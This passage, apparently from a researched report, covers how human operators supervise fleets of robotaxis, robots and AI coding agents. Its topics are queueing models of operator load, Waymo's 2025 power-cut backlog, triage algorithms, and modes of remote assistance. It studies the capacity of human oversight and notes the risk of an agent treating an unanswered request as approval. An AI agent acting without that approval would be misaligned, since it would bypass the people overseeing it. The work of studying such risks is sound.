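| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.7 |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 8 minutes | 3.1 |

The waits are much shorter in the second calculation, partly because stopped agents send fewer requests. With 19 agents, the operator's actual utilisation is about 84%. But more agents are idle, so going from 14 agents to 19 adds only about 3.4 working agents.

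Which calculation fits better depends on what an agent does after asking a question. A coding agent that keeps working on other parts of its task, as GPT-6 Astra can in Codex, may send a second question before anyone has answered the first. That brings the waits closer to what the simple formula gives. Neither calculation includes the extra mistakes operators make as they get busier.

### Shared queues and separate desks

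Suppose five operators each supervise their own 18 agents. The simple formula gives an average wait of 27 minutes in each operator's queue. If the five share a single queue for all 90 agents, the average wait falls to about 4.6 minutes, even though the number of people, the number of requests and the utilisation stay the same. With separate queues, one operator can have nothing to do while another has four agents waiting, which can't happen when they share a queue.

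The benefit of sharing a queue grows with the size of the team. If operators are busy 90% of the time, agents would wait about 2 minutes with a team of ten and less than 10 seconds with a team of 70. A large team can therefore stay busy and still answer quickly, while a person working alone has to keep plenty of time free.

Waymo's remote staff work in a shared pool. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, after which the staff member returns to the pool to wait for a request from any vehicle. If one operations centre fails, another takes over its work. The pool is less flexible than its size suggests, because each request goes only to someone certified to handle that type, and the staff with the most senior certification are all in the United States.

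Some experimental evidence also supports having several people share supervision of a group of robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied this arrangement in an experiment and a simulation, and found signs of spare capacity when operators coordinate. Their simulation suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum load.

Sharing works only if whoever is free can help about as quickly as anyone else. Someone answering a question from a colleague's coding agent may first have to learn about the project. In the five-person team above, requests take up 4.5 of the 5 staff hours available each hour. If unfamiliarity raised the average handling time from 3 minutes to 3.5, the requests would need 5.25 hours. The queue would grow without limit, and the team would be better off with separate desks.

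### When many agents ask at once

All these calculations assume that agents run into trouble independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, explicitly assume that robots perform independent tasks. When a shared cause affects many agents at once, they can fill a queue in minutes even if average utilisation is modest.

Suppose ten operators share a queue for 140 agents. At 70% utilisation, a typical request waits about 13 seconds. Then a fault stops 100 agents at once. The operators can handle ten requests every 3 minutes, so the last agent waits 27 minutes even if no other requests arrive. If other requests kept arriving at the usual rate, the backlog would take up to an hour and 40 minutes to clear. Yet the 100 requests take only five of the 80 staff hours in an eight-hour shift, so a manager looking at figures for the whole shift would see utilisation rise from 70% to 76%.

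This happened during the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some traffic lights were already dark at noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their normal level and replies slowed down. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

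Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The stops are an imperfect measure of the backlog because some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The filing omits how many requests the cars sent and how long they waited for replies, so the backlog cannot be reconstructed. Some reports mistook the 1,593 stops for more than 1,500 stalled cars.

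Part of the problem was that Waymo's rules for when cars should ask staff for confirmation were suited to a smaller fleet. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Staff can easily handle a check that takes a few seconds when twenty cars request it, but the requests can overwhelm them when hundreds of cars ask at every dark junction.

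Waiting cars can also create more requests by getting in the way of other cars. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. This feedback works against the self-limiting effect in the table, where a stopped agent only reduces new requests.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after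 Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new rides did not immediately clear the streets, and The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's usual procedure was to let passengers finish their trips.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, one of the two researchers behind the waiting-time formula for drones, said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

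Hiring for a surge of this size would leave many people idle on normal days. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could add remote staff to match demand, but another could not say how many extra people it had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's main changes instead reduce the number of requests. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have lost power, and it can mark a region as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company's director of product management said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at those lights.

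Zoox, another robotaxi company, can also reduce the number of agents its staff supervise. In its letter to Markey, the company says it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they are too busy, it can bring in more people, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. The last option still works when the whole staff is overloaded, as long as the company acts before the cars get stuck.

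Many problems can affect several AI agents at once. An expired password or a broken test server could stop every coding agent that relies on it, and all of them might ask the operator the same question. One answer would be enough for all of them, but an operator who sees the questions one at a time may not notice that they are the same.

### What the observed ratios count

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per person counts only the people on duty at one time. Keeping about 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each. That is about ten vehicles for every full-time employee, before counting the crews who retrieve stuck cars or the staff who talk to passengers. The ratio also includes all 3,000 vehicles, even any that are charging or parked. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating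 fleet, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

The figures are also from February 2026, when Waymo operated in six US cities. It was in 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

These figures do limit how much help the cars could be getting. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so 11,760 staff hours come to less than 1.8 minutes per ride, even if every remote worker was busy for the entire shift. The actual time per ride is unknown. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds and each person has 43 active cars. The staff are busy 70% of the time if each car asks for help about once every half hour, but only 20% of the time if each car asks about once every hour and three-quarters. Both cases have the same ratio of cars to people, but only the second leaves much room for a surge in requests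 or a larger fleet.

The missing number is how often staff help the cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose it when the office asked. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility said comparisons could mislead because companies measure these things differently.

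The second objection has some merit. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone replies, so a raw count of requests would exaggerate the staff's work. But a count of the requests that people answered, with the average time each one took, would avoid this problem. Waymo also says requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The staff now help with a different mix of problems, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

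Ratios for AI agents are even harder to interpret. They range from three agents per person, typical of the developers Long and colleagues describe, to Cherny's tens of thousands, which get their prompts from other agents. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes an intermediate case where one researcher directed dozens of agents, which wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

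Each person on the Fermat project could supervise so many agents partly because a proof checker tests every step. The researcher does not have to read thousands of lines to find out whether a proof is valid, which would otherwise take up much of the interaction time. Most software has no check this complete. A program can pass all its tests and still do something its user didn't want, so someone has to inspect it, and each agent takes up more of that person's day.

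## How waiting requests are ranked and assigned

When several agents are waiting for help, triage is the process of deciding which request comes first, who answers it, and which requests no person answers. The queueing formulas in the previous section treat all requests alike. In a real queue, a robot blocking a corridor may be waiting behind one whose grip is slightly uncertain, and a better order can help the same staff get more work done.

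### Fleet-DAgger's assignment procedure

Fleet-DAgger repeats this decision at every time step. Each rule in the family has its own priority function, which turns a robot's state and the current policy into a score of zero or more. The rest of the procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Score every robot and sort the robots from highest to lowest.
2. Keep an operator who is restarting a robot there until the restart is complete, and keep an operator who is steering a robot there for a minimum time.
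3. When that time is up, let the operator stay if the robot still has a high priority.
4. Send each free operator to the highest-scoring robot that has no help.
5. Give no help to a robot that scores zero, even if an operator is free.

The minimum time prevents operators from jumping between robots whose scores are close. Hoque and colleagues used five steps in their main simulations and tried values from 1 to 500. Operators left too early with a minimum of one step and stayed longer than the robots needed with 20 or more. Long interventions may also teach the policy less, because the operator soon records situations that their own steering produced. Plain demonstrations have the same weakness, which DAgger was meant to fix.

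A robot with a score of zero is not assigned an operator, so the fleet can use less help as its policy improves. Without zero scores, ten operators would always be helping ten robots, however well the robots were doing.

### Return on human effort

To compare priority functions, Hoque and colleagues use the return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = E[ (M / N) × Σₜ Σᵢ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) / (1 + Σₜ hₜ) ]

M is again the number of operators, and N is the number of robots. The reward r is what robot i earns at step t for taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and the two sums add it up over all robots and all steps. In the experiments, a robot earned 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The number of operators helping a robot at step t is hₜ. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. E is the average over many possible runs, which vary by chance. Apart from the extra 1, the expression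 is the average reward per robot divided by the average working time per operator.

Suppose that under one rule, 100 robots with ten operators complete 500 tasks using 20,000 steps of human help. Hoque and colleagues count human time in hundreds of steps, so the return is 0.1 × 500 / 201, or about 0.25. Another rule might complete 600 tasks with 40,000 steps of help, for a return of about 0.15. The first rule scores higher, but a manager who pays all ten operators for the full shift anyway might prefer the extra 100 tasks.

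The measure also leaves out damage unless the reward accounts for it. A robot that falls over loses the chance to finish its task and uses some of an operator's time, but the fall itself carries no further penalty. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising such failures as an alternative goal for safety-critical work.

### Stopped robots, uncertain robots and robots at risk

Their own priority function is called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. Robots that have broken a constraint, such as by falling over, and cannot continue without a restart come first. Robots whose uncertainty is above a threshold come next, because the policy has few examples to follow in their situation and can learn most from an operator's steering. Robots likely to break a constraint soon come last. The program estimates uncertainty from disagreement between copies of the policy and risk from past failures.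 ThriftyDAgger does much the same, except that risk here means the chance of needing a restart.

At the beginning of training, C.U.R. gives stopped robots a score of zero, so they stay where they are. The new policy is so poor that a restarted robot would probably soon fail again. A restart takes five steps of an operator's time and adds no training data, whereas steering a robot for five steps adds five examples. Operators therefore teach fewer robots until the policy is good enough to make restarts worthwhile. This works in a simulator or a laboratory, but a taxi company couldn't reasonably leave stopped cars in the road while the others learned.

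### Experiments with 100 simulated robots and four real arms

Hoque and colleagues tested the rules on three simulated tasks: a two-legged figure walking, a four-legged ANYmal robot walking, and a four-fingered robot hand manipulating a cube. Each fleet had 100 robots and ten supervisors and ran for 10,000 steps. The simulated supervisors were fully trained control programs that did the tasks well, so they never tired or lost track of a robot. C.U.R. ignored stopped robots for the first 1,000 steps with the walking figure, 250 with the ANYmal and 2,500 with the hand.

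Robots completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under any other rule in all three environments, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. One of the other rules assigned operators at random, with a threshold that gave it about the same expected human time as C.U.R., so C.U.R.'s advantage over that rule came from how the operators spent their time.

Hoque and colleagues then stopped the training and ran each policy for another 10,000 steps. Supervisors could restart robots but not steer them. The table shows how many tasks the fleet completed, averaged over three training runs.

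| How supervisors chose robots during training | Walking figure | ANYmal | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts only, no steering | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain, then stopped | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Uncertain or unlikely to reach the goal, then stopped | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| For comparison: supervisor program controls every robot | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

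Random assignment produced a policy almost as good as C.U.R.'s for the walking figure and a better one for the hand, even though C.U.R. completed more tasks during training. At least on the hand task, then, the best rule for getting work done with help was not the best for teaching the robots to work alone. Random assignment may have done well because it collects more varied examples.

The hand task also shows how helping stopped robots first can backfire. A hand that drops its cube stops until a supervisor restarts it. The task was too hard for the policy to master in 10,000 steps, so restarted hands often dropped the cube again and returned to the front of the queue. Hands needed more restarts during training under C.U.R. than under the other rules, and C.U.R.'s lead in return on human effort was smaller than on the walking tasks. Failure counts can be misleading here, because a hand can't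 drop the cube again until someone restarts it.

Adding supervisors helped only up to a point. On the two walking tasks, fleets with 25 and 50 supervisors did about equally well, and ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort. A single supervisor did nothing but restart robots, because they fell over faster than one person could reset them.

The physical test used four robot arms, each pushing a small cube to a target, and two people who steered them over the internet. C.U.R. slightly outperformed the other rules on every measure. Hoque and colleagues suggest the margin was small because risk was harder to estimate from camera images and because the uncertainty score suited people less well than programs, since people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The two people were members of the research team, and each trial lasted only 250 steps.

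### When operators are not interchangeable

Fleet-DAgger assumes that operators are interchangeable, fully aware of every robot's situation, and able to switch between robots without delay. It also assumes that every restart takes the same time and the network never fails, and it does not account for operator fatigue. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) is designed for operators with different habits. If one operator steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, an ordinary policy may average the two and head straight for the obstacle. IIFL's policy rates every possible action, so it can rate both left and right highly. IIFL measures uncertainty by comparing the ratings of two such policies, and sends operators to robots with high uncertainty before stopped ones.

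In a simulated cube-stacking task with 100 robots, ten supervisors used four different grips. With IIFL, the fleet completed an average of 26.7 tasks, compared with 7.0 under the earlier method, and the return on human effort was 7.84, compared with 2.30. When Datta and colleagues kept the new policy but assigned supervisors at random, the fleet completed no tasks. Ranking clearly mattered here, unlike in the robot-hand results.

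Another test used four real arms and two people, one of whom preferred to push a block clockwise around an obstacle and the other anticlockwise. IIFL completed 36.3 tasks per trial, against 7.0 for the earlier method. Much of this gain came from the policy itself, since the same kind of policy completed 20.3 tasks with restarts but no steering. IIFL needs about 82 times as much computing as the earlier method to choose an action.

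In *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision*, Shen (2026) tried another kind of policy that can represent several good actions, and ranked robots by its prediction error. The policy had a higher success rate on the robot hand task than the network in the original benchmark.

IIFL still assumes that every operator is nearly always right, and it doesn't choose between them. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, match each failure to a person. Their program, ARFA, estimates each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and updates the estimates after every job. It then gives each operator a score for the failure at hand:

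score = capability × (reward − workload)

Capability measures how well the operator's estimated abilities match the job's requirements. The reward is higher for urgent failures and for operators who have been fast in the past. Workload is the operator's share of all the time the team has spent on failures so far. The operator with the highest score gets the job.

In simulation, one operator worked beside the robot and took 10 to 50 seconds per failure, while a remote operator took 40 to 90. The time limit ranged from 100 seconds for the least urgent failures to 50 for the most urgent, so the on-site operator was always fast enough. The team resolved 78% of failures in time with random assignment and 95% with ARFA. Part of the gain came from giving remote operators jobs that suited them better, which raised their success rate from 55% to 82%. The rest came from giving the on-site operator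 more of the jobs. Judging by the success rates, this person handled about 72% of the failures with ARFA, up from about half with random assignment. Genua and colleagues also ran a study with real people, who solved Sudoku puzzles while a nursing robot collected medicines. There too, ARFA reduced the robot's idle time, and it spread the work more evenly.

The scoring formula has a flaw, however. If workload is greater than the reward, the part in brackets is negative, so higher capability lowers the score. For a failure with an urgency of 0.1, an operator with full capability, a good record and 40% of the work so far scores about −0.25. A slower operator with a capability of 0.3 and 60% of the work scores about −0.14 and gets the job. Subtracting workload after multiplying by capability would avoid this.

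### Assigning a whole batch within people's limits

Sending each request to the best available person can also lead to fewer correct answers overall. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more request. On the first, Ana has a 95% chance of being right and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana has a 90% chance and Ben 60%. If Ana takes the first request and Ben the second, the expected number of correct answers is 1.55. Swapping the requests raises it to 1.80.

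Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch at once to avoid this problem. Learning to defer is a technique for deciding which cases a model should handle itself and which it should pass to a person. Their version, DeCCaF, has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the right answer to each case and how likely it is to be correct.
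2. Another model estimates each person's chance of being right on that case. It learns from past decisions and needs only one person's answer per case.
3. A solver assigns every case in the batch to the classifier or to one person, without exceeding anyone's limit. It looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct answers.

Both models give extra weight to more serious mistakes during training, so the final assignment accounts for how serious an error would be. The test task was to review bank account applications that an automated system had flagged as possible fraud. In the main setting, missing a fraud counted as about 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest customer.

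Nine simulated analysts shared the work with the classifier. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. One of the alternatives sent each case to the best person who still had room, as in the example of Ana and Ben. The analysts made more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others, but their error rates did not depend on how many cases they had already reviewed.

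Assigning requests in batches suits work that can wait. Alves and colleagues found that giving the solver more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement. A minute's delay matters little for fraud alerts or overnight code reviews, but it is long for a car stopped at a junction. A team could also use the method to plan who covers which kind of request in the next hour, and use a faster rule to choose individual requests.

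Matching cases to skill can be unfair to good operators. If the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may underrate them. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each analyst randomly chosen cases. This would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining, since people's abilities change.

### Similar requests, bad connections and travel time

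Ranking requests by score alone can send several operators to the same problem. If 20 warehouse robots need help with an unfamiliar kind of box, all 20 may score higher than a robot with a different problem, even though helping one of them may be enough to train the policy to handle that kind of box.

*Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses robots one at a time by how much each would add to those already chosen. Suppose robots P, Q and R have scores of 10, 9 and 6, and P and Q are in nearly the same situation. Ranking by score alone would send two operators to P and Q. This method chooses P first, but Q then adds very little, so the second operator goes to R. The method stops when no remaining robot would add enough to justify a person's time. Oguzhan A. (2024) writes that it is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,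 of the best possible value.

The method also accounts for how likely each robot's connection is to work, since an operator can't steer a robot that keeps dropping off the network. In simulations with 100 robots and several kinds of network, including one based on real 5G data, its return on human effort was up to 3.37 times that of other methods.

The same approach would suit the coding agents from the previous section that all stop because of one expired password, since a second answer would add almost nothing to the first.

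In *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell drop the assumption that switching between robots is instant. Their supervisor has to visit robots in person, so the order of visits determines how much time the supervisor spends travelling. A developer who has to reread a project's log before answering a question about it has a similar problem. Answering three questions about one project in a row may take less time than following a strict ranking that switches between three projects.

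### The price of an operator's time

C.U.R. ranks robots by their current state and a short-term forecast. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) also takes into account how each robot's whole journey is likely to go with and without help. In its model, delivery robots move through a series of waypoints. At each step a robot may advance, stay where it is or get stuck, with probabilities that depend on whether an operator is helping. Finding the best assignment means considering every combination of robot states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the fleet.

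They simplify the task by treating it as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, a player with limited money chooses which machines to play. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them, just as robots keep moving or getting stuck while the operators are busy with others.

The method gives each robot a number called the Whittle index, which is based on an imaginary fee that the fleet pays for every step of an operator's help. A robot's index is the fee at which helping it and not helping it are equally good, so help is worthwhile below that fee but not above it. The M operators go to the M robots with the highest indices, but robots with an index of zero or less get no help.

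Suppose one robot needs an average of 10 steps to finish alone and 4 with help, and each step costs 2 units. Help saves 12 units and takes 4 steps of an operator's time, so the index is 12/4, or 3. Another robot needs 20 steps alone and 10 with help. Help saves 20 units and takes 10 steps, so the index is 2. The operator goes to the first robot, even though helping the second would save more in total. The calculation is this simple only because the chance of finishing is the same at every step and later costs count as much as earlier ones. For robots with many states, a program must calculate an index for each state in advance.

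Each robot's indices depend only on that robot, so the program doesn't need to recalculate them when another robot joins the fleet or an operator goes home. In simulations small enough to calculate the best possible assignment, with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum.

Dahiya and colleagues also compared simpler rules in larger fleets of up to 25 robots. The worst was the reactive rule, which sends operators only to robots that are already stuck. A step spent stuck was penalized twice as heavily as a step spent working, but helping some robots before they got stuck still gave better results. C.U.R. can turn into the reactive rule when a fleet has too few operators, because stopped robots take up everyone's time. Nobody is left to help the robots at risk, and some of those stop too. This happened to the single supervisor with 100 robots.

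The index rule requires the probabilities of success and failure, with and without help. A company with years of records could estimate these for its robots. This would be harder for coding agents, because their tasks differ more and a new AI model may change the figures within weeks. The rule also assumes that operators are identical and robots are independent, and the index exists only if raising the fee for help never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. Of 1,000 randomly generated test problems, between 940 and 999 met the last condition, depending on the weight given to later costs.

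### Ranking requests from AI agents

Requests from AI agents can also be ranked by how much an operator's time achieves. The formula is:

priority = (chance of loss without review − chance of loss after review) × size of loss / minutes of review

The numbers in the table below are made up for illustration. A could be a change to an internal report, B a change to a payment system, and C research that nobody on the team knows enough to check.

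| Request | Chance of loss without review | Chance of loss after review | Size of loss | Review time | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 100 units | 10 minutes | 2 units |
| B | 5% | 4% | 1,000 units | 2 minutes | 5 units |
| C | 60% | 60% | 500 units | 5 minutes | 0 units |

B should go first, although A is six times as likely to fail. C is the most likely to fail and has the largest expected loss, but reviewing it would achieve nothing. C needs another remedy, such as finding an expert or not using the result.

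*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends a ranking of this kind for language model outputs, based on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm it could cause and how long the review would take. In a test on public data where reviewers could check 20% of answers, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk alone on one measure of wrong answers caught, but left less potential harm after review. The result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

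The ranking works best when many requests are waiting. If the operator has only ten minutes and A and B are the only requests, A is the better choice, because reviewing it avoids 20 units of loss and reviewing B avoids only 10. If enough other quick requests like B are waiting, the operator can review five of them in the same ten minutes and avoid 50 units.

What an agent does while it waits also matters. If B's agent stops until someone replies, a delay only loses time, so an agent that is about to act without an answer may need attention first. A two-minute review of B is worth the time but leaves most of the danger in place. B still has an expected loss of 40 units afterward, compared with 10 for A, so it might be better to refuse the action or limit how much money the agent can move.

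The size of the loss is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) describes approving agents' actions as using up a limited supply of human attention, and rejects the assumption that there is one correct answer about which actions are risky. Two developers may reasonably disagree about how bad it would be to delete an old branch of code. A team that shares a queue would have to agree in advance on how bad such losses are, or its members would in effect be using different rankings.

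Some systems leave part of the triage to the agent. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), each agent has a budget for interrupting its user. Before a question reaches the user, the model reviews it against the remaining budget and some of the evidence, then approves, replaces or blocks it. Because the same model writes and reviews the question, it may repeat a misjudgment about what matters. If every agent in a fleet had its own budget, one could use its last interruption on something trivial while another had none left for an emergency. Preventing this would require a shared budget or a ranking that compares requests from different agents.

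### Requests that nobody answers

Ranking requests doesn't add operator time, so shorter waits for some requests mean longer waits for others. In the previous section's example, 18 agents each made one three-minute request an hour and waited 27 minutes on average. Suppose a third of the requests are urgent and always go first. A similar formula gives a wait of about 4 minutes for urgent requests and about 39 for the rest, and the average is still 27.

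With 22 agents, requests would need 66 minutes of the operator's time every hour. The operator would still answer urgent requests within about five minutes on average, but would fall behind by two ordinary requests an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, about 16 would be waiting, and some might never get an answer. A dashboard that showed only the response time for urgent requests would not show this backlog.

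A program can raise a low-ranked request's score as it waits, so that it eventually reaches the top. This works only if the staff have enough time for all the requests. In an overloaded queue it just spreads the delay, and old trivial questions compete with new urgent ones. When staff are short, it is safer to set a time limit and decide in advance what the agent does if no one answers in time. It might drop the action, take a cautious option or hand over unfinished work with a note. Letting it go ahead by default would treat an unanswered request as approved.

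Another approach is to plan work so that fewer requests compete. Dahiya's *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets* combines planning the robots' routes with scheduling the people who help them. A team could similarly avoid starting ten coding tasks that are all likely to need a decision at the same time.

### When the scores are wrong

Small errors in the estimates can reverse a ranking. Request B's priority depends on the estimate that a review reduces the chance of loss from 5% to 4%. If the review reduced it only to 4.8%, B would be worth 1 unit per minute and would come after A. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a drop from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 reviewed cases and as many similar unreviewed ones. Few teams will have that much data on one kind of request, especially for rare failures that cause large losses, so many of these scores will be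 informed guesses.

Picking the highest scores also tends to pick overestimates. If 100 requests were equally valuable but their scores contained random errors, the top request would be the one with the largest error in its favour. The operator would then find many top-ranked requests less valuable than expected and some low-ranked ones more serious.

These scores can be rough. Datta and colleagues compared IIFL's uncertainty score with the actual difference between the robot's action and the expert's. The correlation was 0.69 with two copies of the policy and 0.80 with five, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In DeCCaF's fraud test, the estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were worse than chance when the cost of rejecting an honest customer was lowest. In one of the two scenarios with that cost, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. It did better in the other,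 possibly because its estimates for the classifier remained reliable.

Operators' records won't reveal all these errors, because people mostly see the requests that scored high. A low-scoring request that caused serious damage may never be reviewed, and a program that learns only from reviewed cases will keep scoring similar requests low. The random assignments that Alves and colleagues suggest for comparing analysts could also help find such requests. If ten operators each spent 5% of an eight-hour shift on randomly chosen low-ranked requests, at three minutes each, they would check 80 a day. If 1% of those requests were serious, the team would find about 16 in 20 working days.

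## How operators answer, and what happens when they are wrong

An operator who takes a request may answer with one word, suggest a route, approve a plan or take the controls. Some of these answers require the operator to understand much more about the situation than others, and some give the agent more chance to catch the operator's mistake before acting on it.

### From a one-word answer to driving the car

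In 2026 letters to Senator Edward Markey, seven companies described what their remote staff may do. The simplest job is to answer a question about what a camera shows, such as whether a Waymo car is clean. Operators can also give advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the car works out whether and how to follow it.

With approval, the car proposes the plan instead of the operator. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops and sends an operator a description of the scene and a plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if something is in the way. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

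The table compares the companies. The delays come from the letters and from follow-up answers to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way communication delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
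| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, tell the car to move or stop | 300 milliseconds from car to operator, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route, nudge or reboot the car, drive it as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths, move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
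| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Tesla gives its operators the most control. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a crew.

Waymo's staff do not drive its cars. The closest they come is using a tool to move a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

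Direct control can rescue a car whose software has no workable plan, but it gives the software less chance to overrule an operator's bad decision. Tesla's speed limit reduces the harm a mistake can do, because a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

An operator can reboot a car or restart a coding session with little understanding of the problem, but the agent may lose what it had worked out and run into the same problem again.

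Operators do some of their work outside the car's software. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an operator in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries.

### How much communication delay matters

If an operator drives a car over a connection that takes 250 milliseconds each way, the operator sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and each command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. In that half second, the car travels about 6.7 metres at 30 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and less than half a metre at 2 mph, so remote driving has to be slow. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research or federal standard has set a similar limit for remote advice.

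The same delay matters less for advice, because the car still does its own steering and braking. Waymo says an answer takes seconds on average, including the time the operator needs to look and reply. If the total were five seconds, moving a request from an overseas centre to a US one would cut it by only 0.2 seconds. The time a person takes to answer is probably a much larger part of the wait than the longer overseas delays that Markey's office criticises.

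A scene can also change while the operator is thinking, so the car has to check the advice before following it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The vehicle also has to stay safe if no answer comes. Aurora requires this of its trucks, which can, for instance, pull off the freeway.

### Arriving in the middle of a problem

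To give a useful answer, an operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the agent, how to interpret it and what is likely to happen next. A driver builds this up continuously. A remote operator may first see the scene after the car has stopped, without having seen what led up to it. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that situation awareness differs significantly between remote operation and normal driving. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, lists the lack of physical sensations and sound among the difficulties.

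Even people sitting in the car need time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover studies, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures don't apply directly to remote staff, who may have more to work out but are often helping a car that has already stopped.

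An operator who responds quickly to a request may still take a long time to resolve it. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants handled routine requests from automated vehicles, sometimes with a second task to do. The second task affected how long they took to finish a request, but had no significant effect on how quickly they reacted to it. A manager who measured only reaction times would miss this effect.

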